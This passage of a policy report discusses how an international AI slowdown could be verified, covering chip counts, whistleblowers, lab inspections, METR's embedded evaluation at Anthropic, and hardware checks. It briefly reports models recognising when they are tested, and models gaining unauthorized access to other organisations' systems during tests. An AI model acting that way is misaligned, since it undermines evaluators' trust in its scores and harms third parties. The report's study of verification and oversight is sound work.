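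In Plan A's scenario, the count takes place in 2029, when 2,800 chips are 0.001 percent of the world's total. This implies a stock of 280 million chips. One percent of that is 2.8 million chips, enough for $10^{26}$ FLOP in about a day. As the stock grows, verifiers must reduce their percentage error to keep the number of unaccounted-for chips the same.

### Money, staff and informants

Buying or renting chips and hiring people to use them both leave payment records, which Scher suggests financial intelligence could detect. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, collected examples from the smuggling trade, including a reported $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s and arrests in Singapore over servers worth $390 million. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, trade data and company registers. It identified 50 diverted shipments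 worth about $13.4 million and at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought.

At the prices in these cases, $13.4 million buys a few hundred chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is more than a thousand times larger. Public records can therefore reveal a smuggling route without showing how many chips moved along it. A government that can read bank transfers would do better, but it might still struggle to tell a secret AI project from an ordinary customer avoiding export controls.

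Hiring data is most useful when a project needs rare specialists. If several well-known researchers leave their jobs and do not turn up anywhere else, a rival government may notice. It would learn much less from hiring data about a project in which AI agents did most of the work.

Governments also intercept communications and recruit spies. The nuclear arms treaties from SALT I to New START expressly allowed national technical means of verification and forbade each side to interfere with the other's. Intercepted messages can reveal what a project is for, which overhead photographs cannot. Their value depends more on how carelessly people talk than on the number of chips. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap but also increase noise and disinformation, making human sources more important. Governments seldom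 publish how often such methods succeed, so outsiders can only guess.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. How well whistleblowing works depends heavily on how many people know the secret, as *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* also points out. Suppose each of them has a 1 percent chance per year of reporting it. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one comes forward within a year is

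$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 40\%.$$

If 500 know, it is above 99 percent. Automated research would weaken this check by reducing the number of people who have to know.

The one percent figure is a guess, and it may be far too high for a closed society. The tens of thousands of people in the Soviet biological weapons programme produced one convincing report in 14 years, or very roughly one per 100,000 person-years at most. Many of them knew only part of the programme.

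Rewards and asylum are meant to make insiders more likely to report violations. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. CNAS has proposed a reward programme for reporting chip smuggling. A treaty between states may produce no fines to share, so its members would have to put up the money beforehand. For someone whose relatives still live under the violator's control, asylum for the whole family may matter more than cash. Rewards also attract reports motivated by grudges or based on honest mistakes, particularly where permitted and forbidden research look alike, so somebody has to check each report.

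Lie detection might help check compliance. The CIA and NSA require all their staff to take polygraph tests, even though scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could be of some use if it prompts further investigation.

### Published research and released models

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He guessed that the reason was a secret bomb project and wrote to Stalin. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, now routinely reads the scientific literature, and Scher thinks verifiers could do the same for AI. Monitoring publications would mainly catch people who break the rules openly, for example because they object to them. A sudden stop in publication would be weaker evidence than it was in 1942, because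 leading AI companies already leave many of their methods unpublished.

Released models are also evidence, because anyone with access can test them. Suppose a country accepts a cap of $10^{25}$ FLOP. A year later, one of its companies releases a model as good as those that took $10^{26}$ FLOP when the cap began. At the rate Barnett cites, better algorithms would account for a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 3.3 for the company to explain. If the agreement had also banned algorithmic research, the company would have to explain the full factor of ten.

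An undeclared training run would explain a surprisingly high score, but so would a breakthrough on the scale of the Transformer, better training data, or training on a rival's outputs. Nobody can yet predict reliably how much a given change in inputs will improve a model, and some models recognise when they are being tested, which makes their scores harder to trust. Scher therefore treats a surprising score only as a reason to investigate. Testing DeepSeek-V3, for instance, could measure its abilities but not the number of chips used to train it.

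The method does not work for models that nobody outside can test. A company that cheats to win customers has to release something eventually, but a government that wants a model for cyberattacks, or for designing the next model, can keep it secret for as long as it likes.

### What an alarm is worth

Most of these signals are weak, so a verifying body would have to combine them. Suppose its analysts start with a 20 percent probability that a country is cheating, and that they review all the outside evidence once a year. The review raises an alarm 60 percent of the time if the country is cheating and 5 percent of the time if it is not. After an alarm, the probability of cheating is

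$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = 75\%.$$

After a quiet year it is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 9.5\%.$$

A 75 percent probability that a country has broken the rules is a good reason to demand an inspection but a poor one for severe sanctions, since one in four countries accused on that basis would be innocent.

Nobody has measured these rates for AI. A 60 percent catch rate is modest by nuclear standards; *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites an IAEA target of about 90 percent for detecting significant diversions of nuclear material. At 90 percent, the probability of cheating would fall to 2.6 percent after a year without an alarm, but would rise only to 82 percent after an alarm. Reducing false alarms would do more to make an alarm convincing. If the review still caught 60 percent of cheats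 but accused only 1 percent of honest countries, an alarm would raise the probability to 94 percent.

A government's conclusion also depends on how likely it thought cheating was beforehand. A government that started at 50 percent would still think cheating 30 percent likely after a year without an alarm. One that started at 5 percent would reach only 39 percent after an alarm, and might reasonably refuse to act on it. Two governments could therefore accept the same report and still disagree about whether the other side was honest.

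Signals are harder to combine when they share a source. Two independent alarms would raise the probability from the original 20 percent to 97 percent, but if the second only repeats the first, the probability stays at 75 percent. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies believed that the country had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Nearly all their information came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Public knowledge about AI chips has a milder form of this weakness. Epoch AI produced the count of the stock, the share traced to owners and the best-known estimate of smuggling, so one mistake in its data could affect all three.

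Quiet years can mislead in the same way. If each review had an independent 60 percent chance of catching a cheat, three quiet years would lower the probability of cheating from 20 percent to below 2. But if the 60 percent means that reviews always find some kinds of project and never find others, the second and third quiet years would add almost nothing, and the probability would stay near 10 percent. A drone flight likewise adds little to a satellite pass, because both show only the outside of the building. A chip count and an informant are a better pair, since they usually fail for different reasons.

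### How long a secret site might stay hidden

Published estimates mostly cover how much compute a country could hide, with little on how long it could keep it hidden. Plan A's range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent is an amount of compute. Astral Codex Ten's figure of more than a decade is the time the hidden chips would need to produce a decisive advantage, and it doesn't cover whether anyone would find them first.

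Outsiders have the best chance of detecting new construction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that the largest sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, so satellites can photograph them many times before they are fully running. Outsiders would not get this warning from a smaller site, or from one that was already full of chips when the agreement began.

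If each yearly review had an independent 60 percent chance of detecting a secret project, 40 percent of such projects would remain undetected after the first review, 16 percent after the second and 6 percent after the third. If the reviews instead always missed the same 40 percent, those projects would never be detected. An average detection time would not show this difference.

Past weapons programmes suggest that even something as conspicuous as a nuclear reactor can stay hidden for years. Syria began building one in its eastern desert in about 2001, and American intelligence became convinced of its purpose only in 2007, after obtaining photographs from inside. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for longer, and the average time to detection would be higher still if it included programmes that nobody ever discovered.

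The 202,000 missing chips would take about two weeks to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP, so a yearly review would usually come months after the training run had ended.

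## Inspectors and records inside AI companies

An inspector working inside an AI company can notice a training run while it is under way, rather than inferring it a year later from a surprisingly good model. This works only if the developer is known and admits inspectors, and its value depends on who decides what the inspector sees. A record of a forbidden run is strong evidence of a violation wherever it is found, but records that show no forbidden run are much weaker evidence of compliance unless the inspector can independently check that none are missing.

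### Whole-lab inspection

The most thorough proposal comes from Choussat and Khoja, researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, who call it whole-lab inspection. It drops the demand that monitoring protect companies' secrets. They were answering sceptics of a slowdown, who commonly assume that the United States and China would accept only monitoring that protected those secrets. The technology for that kind of monitoring cannot yet withstand a government determined to tamper with it.

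Each country would send inspectors into the other's leading AI companies. They could walk through offices and data centers, question staff and examine hardware. They would also have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and measurements of chip use, which is roughly what a company's own head of security can see. Nobody could read all of this, so the inspectors would have AI systems, either the company's own or outside ones they trusted, search it for possible violations. People would then investigate anything the search found.

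Choussat and Khoja think this needs no new technology because the records already exist. They say most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and constantly log experiments to keep track of compute.

Inspectors could use these records to check limits that outsiders would mostly have to take on trust. For AI-run research, they would look first at the jobs using the most compute and ask whether each was meant to improve future models. They could limit how long agents work unattended, watch how much compute goes to internal inference, and make sure no AI system starts a training run or approves a release. For post-training, they would measure how much a model had improved and read the training data to see which skills it targeted. An agreement could then permit training for safety or medicine while forbidding most other kinds. Inspectors could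 also confirm that a data center converted to inference was not training models.

Looking at the largest jobs first greatly reduces the work. Suppose forbidden research takes 5 percent of a company's compute, and inspectors pick jobs at random, with each job's chance proportional to the compute it used. After $n$ picks, the chance of having picked at least one forbidden job is

$$1 - 0.95^{n},$$

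which passes 95 percent at 59 picks. If inspectors recognise forbidden work only half the time, they need 119. A small team could manage that every month. But the sum assumes that the logs are complete and that inspectors make their mistakes independently. If a misleading description fools every reader in the same way, picking more jobs doesn't help.

AI searches of company records can also miss incidents, even when the company wants to find them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company used an AI agent to look for tests in which its models might have reached the internet. The agent scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases of unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff came across a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic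 then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

The political obstacles are larger than the technical ones. In June 2026 the US government required a licence before even Anthropic's own foreign staff could use the company's strongest models. Whole-lab inspection would require the same government to let Chinese inspectors into the offices where Anthropic builds its next models. Choussat and Khoja accept that the political will is lacking, and expect that a crisis could create it quickly. They point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. That is a fair precedent for admitting a rival's inspectors, though a warhead count reveals far less than a company's code does.

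### Embedded evaluators

The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would be easier to arrange than whole-lab inspectors, because they come from outside organizations that the company has agreed to work with and no rival government takes part. They assess how dangerous the company's models and practices are, whereas whole-lab inspectors would check whether the company had broken a specific limit.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement of this kind on October 15, 2026. It gave six METR employees company laptops, desks and access to internal tools, roughly matching what its own risk assessment teams have, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. In the lowest, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit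 SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

METR does not need Anthropic's permission to publish its findings. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and it decides what falls into them. METR can tell the public what kind of material was removed and whether it agrees with the removal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. The company has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

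OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choices but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI are among the signatories of a White House accord on independent evaluation, which asks for much less than employee-level access.

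Six people are very few for a company of Anthropic's size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell also thinks the comparison Anthropic makes with bank examiners counts against the company, because large banks get whole teams of examiners. Even a large team can miss a great deal. About 65 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders at its London office lost about $6 billion.

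### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear power plants in 1978. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island the following year, it expanded the program to at least two inspectors per plant. Federal rules require plants to give inspectors an on-site office and the same immediate access as regular employees, and forbid staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming.

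This is very close to the access METR has at Anthropic, except that the NRC's inspectors have a legal right to it, while METR depends on an invitation. The inspectors are government employees, and the NRC gets most of its funding from fees that plant owners have to pay, so no owner can threaten to take its money elsewhere. The NRC also moves inspectors to another plant after some years so they don't grow too close to the staff. If inspectors find a serious problem, the NRC can order the reactor to shut down, whereas embedded evaluators can only publish what they find.

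Resident inspectors still missed one of the worst problems in the industry's history. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. Workers discovered the hole in March 2002, after years of corrosion. Inspectors had been on site throughout, but few people ever saw the lid, and the NRC had relied on the company's written account of its condition. The operator later admitted that employees had given the NRC false information about the lid, and paid $28 million. An evaluator at an AI company will often have to rely on the company's account of a training run in the same way.

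### What METR could establish at Anthropic

The best test of inside access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any increase was due to AI. The work began before the embedded evaluators arrived, under older terms that let Anthropic redact anything not public.

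METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and internal documents on what AI had contributed to research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's full list. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant data. Anthropic also did part of the review work itself, as two of its researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for METR.

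METR's main estimate is that scores for Anthropic's models on Anthropic's internal capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the ratio fell to 1.4, which may mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

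METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team disagreed internally, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Progress on messier work may be slower. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers.

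The staff surveys are the weakest part of the evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the company's measured progress had only doubled. Both numbers can be right if staff save time on tasks that were not holding the research back. But in May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and pointed to its own research showing that people estimate such gains badly.

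This uncertainty matters for the example ladder in an earlier section, whose first trigger is AI assistance that speeds up a developer's progress by at least 50 percent. If progress has doubled and AI explains 80 percent of the gain, AI has added 80 percent and the trigger is met. If the true speed-up is 1.3 times and AI explains the same share, AI has added only 24 percent. Whoever drafts a trigger like this should therefore say whether the best estimate or the low end of the range must reach the threshold.

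Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted in a statement that this makes METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He defended the redactions by saying that the evidence was commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full version, which is about 100 pages long.

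METR learned of three unreleased models and when their training had finished, the last in September or October. An outsider could not have found this out. A list of training dates would be more useful for checking a halt than any estimate of speed, provided that the company had left nothing off it.

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's private central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. The public wording was defensible, but it left readers more certain than the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic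 risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A review METR had published two weeks earlier shows how much weaker the evidence is without such access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from models pursuing unintended goals was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Unpublished examples also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker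 than it looked from outside.

### Lighter tools

Most companies have not admitted evaluators on these terms, but some tools need fewer people or less trust. These tools are most useful together, because one can often detect what another misses.

The cheapest way to preserve evidence is for a company to save its training logs and its agents' transcripts for a later audit, and to give the verifying body a digital fingerprint of each file when it is saved. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file's contents. It doesn't reveal the contents, but any later change to the file would produce a different code, so inspectors could open the files years afterwards and know that nobody had rewritten them. The fourth incident that Anthropic found in August had happened in January, and the company could find it only because it had kept the transcripts. However, seven months is a long delay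 during a halt, and a fingerprint can't show that the company logged everything it did.

Advance registration makes those records easier to judge. Before a large experiment, researchers file a plan stating its purpose, method and maximum compute. Any large job without a plan is then a violation, so inspectors need not work out what it was for. Similarly, leading medical journals have refused since 2005 to publish clinical trials that were not registered before they enrolled patients, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result. AI researchers change their minds more often than trial doctors do, and AI agents can propose thousands of experiments a day, so registration is practical only above some threshold of compute. About half of the published innovations that Barnett examined would have fitted on eight chips, so similar work could escape registration.

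In automated code review, an AI system reads each change to a company's code and flags anything that resembles a forbidden method. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already lists reviews of code changes among its safeguards against misbehaving models, so a verifying body could build on that practice. False alarms would take up most of the inspectors' time. If 10 of 10,000 weekly changes were forbidden, and the system caught 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest, inspectors would have to read about 108 changes to find eight. Many of the flagged changes would be hard to classify even after inspectors read them, because code that makes a model cheaper to run often makes the next one cheaper to train.

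Signed statements cost almost nothing. Several employees who would know about a violation, such as the head of pretraining and the manager of the computing cluster, sign declarations that the company has complied, and the law punishes false ones. American chief executives and finance chiefs have had to certify their companies' accounts in this way since 2002. That year Weston Smith, the finance chief of the hospital company HealthSouth, balked at certifying accounts he knew to be false. He eventually signed, but went to federal investigators a few months later. A signature is weak evidence of compliance, and requiring one is useful mainly because it forces a few people to choose between lying and speaking up.

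The table ranks all six arrangements, with the strongest evidence first.

| Arrangement | What it can establish | What it misses | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-lab inspection | Which experiments took place, and who ordered them | Work at undeclared sites | Very high, because a rival sees nearly everything |
| Embedded evaluators | Whether the company's account of its work is accurate | Data the company withholds or a small team has no time to read | Moderate |
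| Records kept for audit | What happened on a logged system, even much later | Work that nobody logged | Low until somebody opens them |
| Advance registration | Whether a large job matches a plan filed beforehand | Small experiments and misleading plans | Moderate, but heavy for exploratory research |
| Automated code review | Whether new code resembles a listed method | Methods that nobody has listed | Moderate, mostly from false alarms |
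| Signed statements | Who is liable if the claim is false | Whatever the signers do not know or will lie about | Very low |

Companies should start keeping fingerprinted records before anyone agrees on who may read them, because no one can honestly create those records later. The other tools can wait until there is an agreement.

### Secrets, independence, competition and privacy

Companies object that inspectors would take their trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that these secrets leak anyway, but Anthropic's redactions suggest that the company thinks many of its own have not leaked. During a halt, a leak would harm more than the company's profits, because if an inspector learned how to train a better model with fewer chips, their own government would be more tempted to cheat.

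A neutral evaluator could protect a company's secrets by reading everything and reporting only its conclusions, but readers could rely on those conclusions only as far as they trusted the evaluator. The Chinese government has little reason to rely on METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, though American readers may trust it. Evaluators chosen jointly by the American and Chinese governments would help, but someone would still have to decide what information they could take away in their notes.

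Another worry is that evaluators depend on the companies they assess. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but the companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An evaluator that embarrassed a company might lose that access. METR's record is reassuring. Just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR published its finding that the company had understated the acceleration. But one organization's good conduct is a poor substitute for the legal right of entry that nuclear inspectors have.

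Competition law complicates inspection when the same evaluator works for several rivals, as METR does. If the evaluator told each company how fast the others were moving, a court might see an illegal exchange of information even if the companies never agreed to slow down. American antitrust agencies used to regard an exchange of data as safe if a third party collected the data, it was at least three months old, and it came from at least five companies, none of which supplied more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023, and the few companies at the AI frontier would have struggled to meet its conditions anyway. The risk is much lower if the evaluator reports on each company separately and keeps each company's plans confidential. Congress could remove most of the remaining risk by requiring inspections.

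Employees also have reason to object to whole-lab inspection, because it would let officials of a foreign government read their messages. That government could threaten the relatives of a researcher who has family there. Choussat and Khoja observe that employers already record keystrokes, but employers don't have that power over an employee's family. It would be better for inspectors to begin with job logs and the transcripts of AI agents, and to open personal messages only when those give cause for suspicion. As agents do more of the research, inspectors would miss less by not reading people's messages.

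### The laboratory nobody has declared

The most serious objection is that inspecting a known laboratory tells a government almost nothing about a hidden one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is cheating at a declared laboratory, a 10 percent chance that it is cheating at a secret one, and an 80 percent chance that it is honest. Inspectors at the declared laboratory would catch 90 percent of violations there, and they find nothing. The probability of cheating is then

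$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 12\%,$$

down from 20 percent. Nearly all of the remaining suspicion falls on the secret laboratory, which has become slightly more likely than before, at 11 percent. And if the government had believed from the start that its rival would cheat only in secret, a clean inspection would have changed nothing.

To detect secret sites, Choussat and Khoja propose counting the world's chips and comparing the total with the compute at declared laboratories. This helps, but such counts are still too inaccurate to rule out a large secret site.

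Inspectors at known laboratories can also help detect secret projects elsewhere. The people running a secret project are likely to want experienced researchers, working code and perhaps a copy of an existing model, and the easiest place to get them is a company that already has them. Inspectors inside that company could notice senior staff leaving without explanation, or an unusually large transfer of files. They would be much less likely to notice a project whose organizers took what they needed before the inspectors arrived.

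## Checking what AI chips are used for

An inspector who reads a company's logs to check whether it kept its promise also learns its secrets. Engineers are therefore developing checks that would give a verifying body only one narrow fact at a time. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (August 2026), published by Amodo, a hardware company working on such checks, gives three examples. A company might prove that a group of chips ran only inference, that the model on them had passed certain tests, or that a training run used the agreed code and data. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds checks on the size and speed of the computing resources used.

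Counting chips cannot show what they are used for, because the same chip can serve customers in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) points out that computing power has many more ordinary uses than nuclear material does. The checks on use require the operator's cooperation, so they work only on chips the operator has declared.

### Telling training from inference

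When thousands of chips train one model, each processes a share of the data and calculates how the model should change. The chips then exchange these changes, update the model and start the next step together. This produces very heavy traffic between servers, and the cluster's power draw tends to rise and fall with the steps. During inference, each server mostly handles its own requests and sends out little more than text.

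Workload classification uses these differences. Software analyzes measurements of power and traffic, without reading the traffic's contents, and estimates what kind of work produced them. The verifying body has to trust the sensors. The software can work well when nobody is disguising their workloads, but researchers don't yet know whether detection or disguise would prevail as both improve. Classifiers are therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than for proving a violation.

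It also can't show who the inference is for. This would matter if a government enforced a temporary pause by making companies use all their compute for inference for outside customers, as Lifland and colleagues suggest.

### Limiting the links between chips

A verifying body could slow training instead of watching for it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers removing the cables that carry about 400 gigabytes per second between server racks and capping each rack's connection at about 100 kilobytes per second.

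Text services could work under the cap because text takes up very little space. In late 2025 Google had the equivalent of about 3 million H100s and processed 480 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a month. At that rate, a rack with the capacity of 100 H100s would handle about 6,000 tokens, or roughly 20 kilobytes, a second. Services that produce video would need to send much more data.

Suppose one training step requires a server to send a 10-gigabyte update. The original cables could carry it in a fortieth of a second, but under the cap it would take about 28 hours. Sending the updates for a run with 1,000 such steps would take more than three years. In practice the delay would be shorter, because researchers have found ways to train with far less communication.

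Reinforcement learning weakens the measure further. The model spends much of the run attempting tasks, which is inference, and needs fast links mainly when it learns from the results. The essay concludes that the limits tested so far might hardly slow training at all. It would have confidence in them only if verifiers added at least one of three stricter checks:

- They account for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation or memory.
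- They erase the chips' memory every few minutes and reload an approved model.
- They rerun outputs so accurately that less than 0.01 percent of the traffic could carry anything undeclared. Current prototypes leave about 1 percent, a hundred times too much.

A verifier can check that memory is empty by having the chips fill it with random data and then asking for pieces of that data at short notice. A chip that answers promptly has no room for anything else. This may be impractical, because verifiers would have to account for more than 99.99 percent of a rack's memory, including parts that ordinary software cannot reach. The essay's author later became more optimistic about the other two checks and expected prototypes within months.

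With current training methods, any of the three might delay progress by at least a year. The essay does not extend this estimate to a situation where AI systems are already inventing new methods quickly, because training does not in principle have to use more communication than inference.

### Recording work and rerunning samples

A more exact check is to repeat some of the work and see whether the result is the same. For inference, it would go roughly as follows:

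1. The company declares which model and software its servers are running.
2. Devices on the network cables, called taps, record what enters and leaves each server, or keep only a digital fingerprint of it.
3. The verifying body picks some of the recorded outputs at random, and the company supplies the inputs that produced them.
4. A trusted machine runs the declared model on those inputs and compares the results.
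5. Only the verdict leaves that machine.

The same idea can work for training. The company saves copies of the model as it trains. The verifying body starts from one copy, reruns the declared code on the declared data, and checks that the result matches the next copy.

nacicankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, emphasises that taps can be added to any existing AI data center, either where it connects to the outside world or between its servers. Verifiers can store what the taps record and check it later, which would help if an agreement did not yet have a finished system for rerunning work.

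Rivals would still have to trust the taps and the machine that reruns the samples. The American and Chinese governments would each be unlikely to accept results from a computer that the other built and controls. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tries to avoid this problem by repeating the computation more than once, cross-checking the results and physically guarding the equipment. Zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, could later replace the repeated runs, but they are not yet practical for this.

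*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sets the standard that such a system should be very likely to catch any cheating large enough to matter. The equipment should also leave the data center as secure as it was before.

Random samples can catch fairly small violations. The sum is the same as for inspectors picking jobs from a company's logs. If a fraction $f$ of the logged work is prohibited, $k$ random samples catch at least one prohibited item with a probability of

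$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

A 95 percent chance takes about 300 samples if $f$ is 1 percent and about 3,000 if $f$ is 0.1 percent. The number of samples needed barely depends on the total amount of logged work, so checking a large data center need not take many more samples than checking a small one.

This assumes that honest work always matches when rerun, but AI chips can give slightly different answers to the same question, for example because they add numbers in a different order. Suppose 1 percent of honest samples fail to match. In 300 samples, an honest company would then produce about three mismatches, and a company with 1 percent prohibited work would produce about six. Chance could easily account for that difference, so verifiers would need roughly 1,600 samples to catch 95 percent of such violators while wrongly accusing 5 percent of honest companies.

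Checking more samples from the log cannot reveal work that was never logged. If a company runs some chips without taps, verifiers could check every logged output and still miss the work done on those chips. They therefore need a separate estimate of how much computing the company's chips did, to compare with how much the logged work required.

### Security features in chips and devices around them

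AI chips could produce part of this record themselves. Many already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only if its software carries an approved digital signature. Some also offer confidential computing, in which a chip processes data in a protected area and can issue a signed statement about the software running there. For verification, a chip would keep traces of its work and sign them for later analysis.

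In principle, a chip's built-in security features give the most complete view of what it did, but the verifier has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. Companies added these features mainly to protect customers from hackers, whereas a verifier would need them to work against a government that owns the chip and can take it apart. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Mauricio Baker of RAND and four colleagues, warns that owners might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

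Devices outside the chip avoid some of this because rival governments can inspect them together before installation. These devices include taps and analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power. Verifiers would use the sensor readings to estimate a data center's total computing, then compare that estimate with what the declared jobs should have needed. Any large gap would suggest undeclared work. This supplies the separate estimate that sampling lacks, at least for data centers the verifiers know about.

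The estimate has to be quite accurate. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a trial that aims for an error of at most 10 percent when converting power to computing. In a data center with 100,000 H100s, that margin equals the work of 10,000 chips, enough to reach the step 3 cap of the example ladder in about a month.

### Six layers that cover for one another

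Because every method has a weakness, Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification. These are security features on chips, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. The last three depend on people. To be complete, each layer has to check that declared work took place as described and followed the rules, that known data centers did nothing else, and that nobody has hidden large numbers of chips.

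The layers are meant to fail for different reasons. A flaw in a chip's design might defeat the first layer, but it wouldn't stop an engineer from reporting a violation. A project with a few loyal staff might have no whistleblower, but its chips would still draw power. If each layer missed a violation half the time and all six were independent, the chance of missing it would be

$$0.5^6 \approx 1.6\%.$$

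Real layers would overlap more than this. Taps and sensors would probably depend on trusted computers to analyse what they record, so one break-in could compromise both. Whistleblowing and interviews both work badly when few people know the secret. If the six layers worked only as well as three independent ones, the chance of missing the violation would be 12.5 percent.

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect that violators could get around the three hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. The plan covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so it would leave out much of the algorithmic research that fits on a single server.

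### What existing equipment can verify

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judges which AI agreements governments could verify immediately and which would become verifiable after five years of serious effort. It assumes that training can be spread over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve fast, that militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work. Its conclusions should therefore hold even if verification proves difficult.

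Agreements to pool resources for a shared project can be verified today. So can agreements to share knowledge about AI risks or to share chips, if the giver can accept the risk that the receiver will misuse them. Rules on what data centers compute, including a halt on training, cannot be verified today but could be within five years. A system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies might also be verifiable by then, but detailed rules for AI weapons would still be hard to check.

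According to the report, "many AI agreements could be implemented verifiably today", but most of these are agreements to share something. To enforce a limit on development, governments would need purpose-built verification devices in the data centers. They would also need a shared data center that each side had inspected and that could analyse evidence without exposing secrets.

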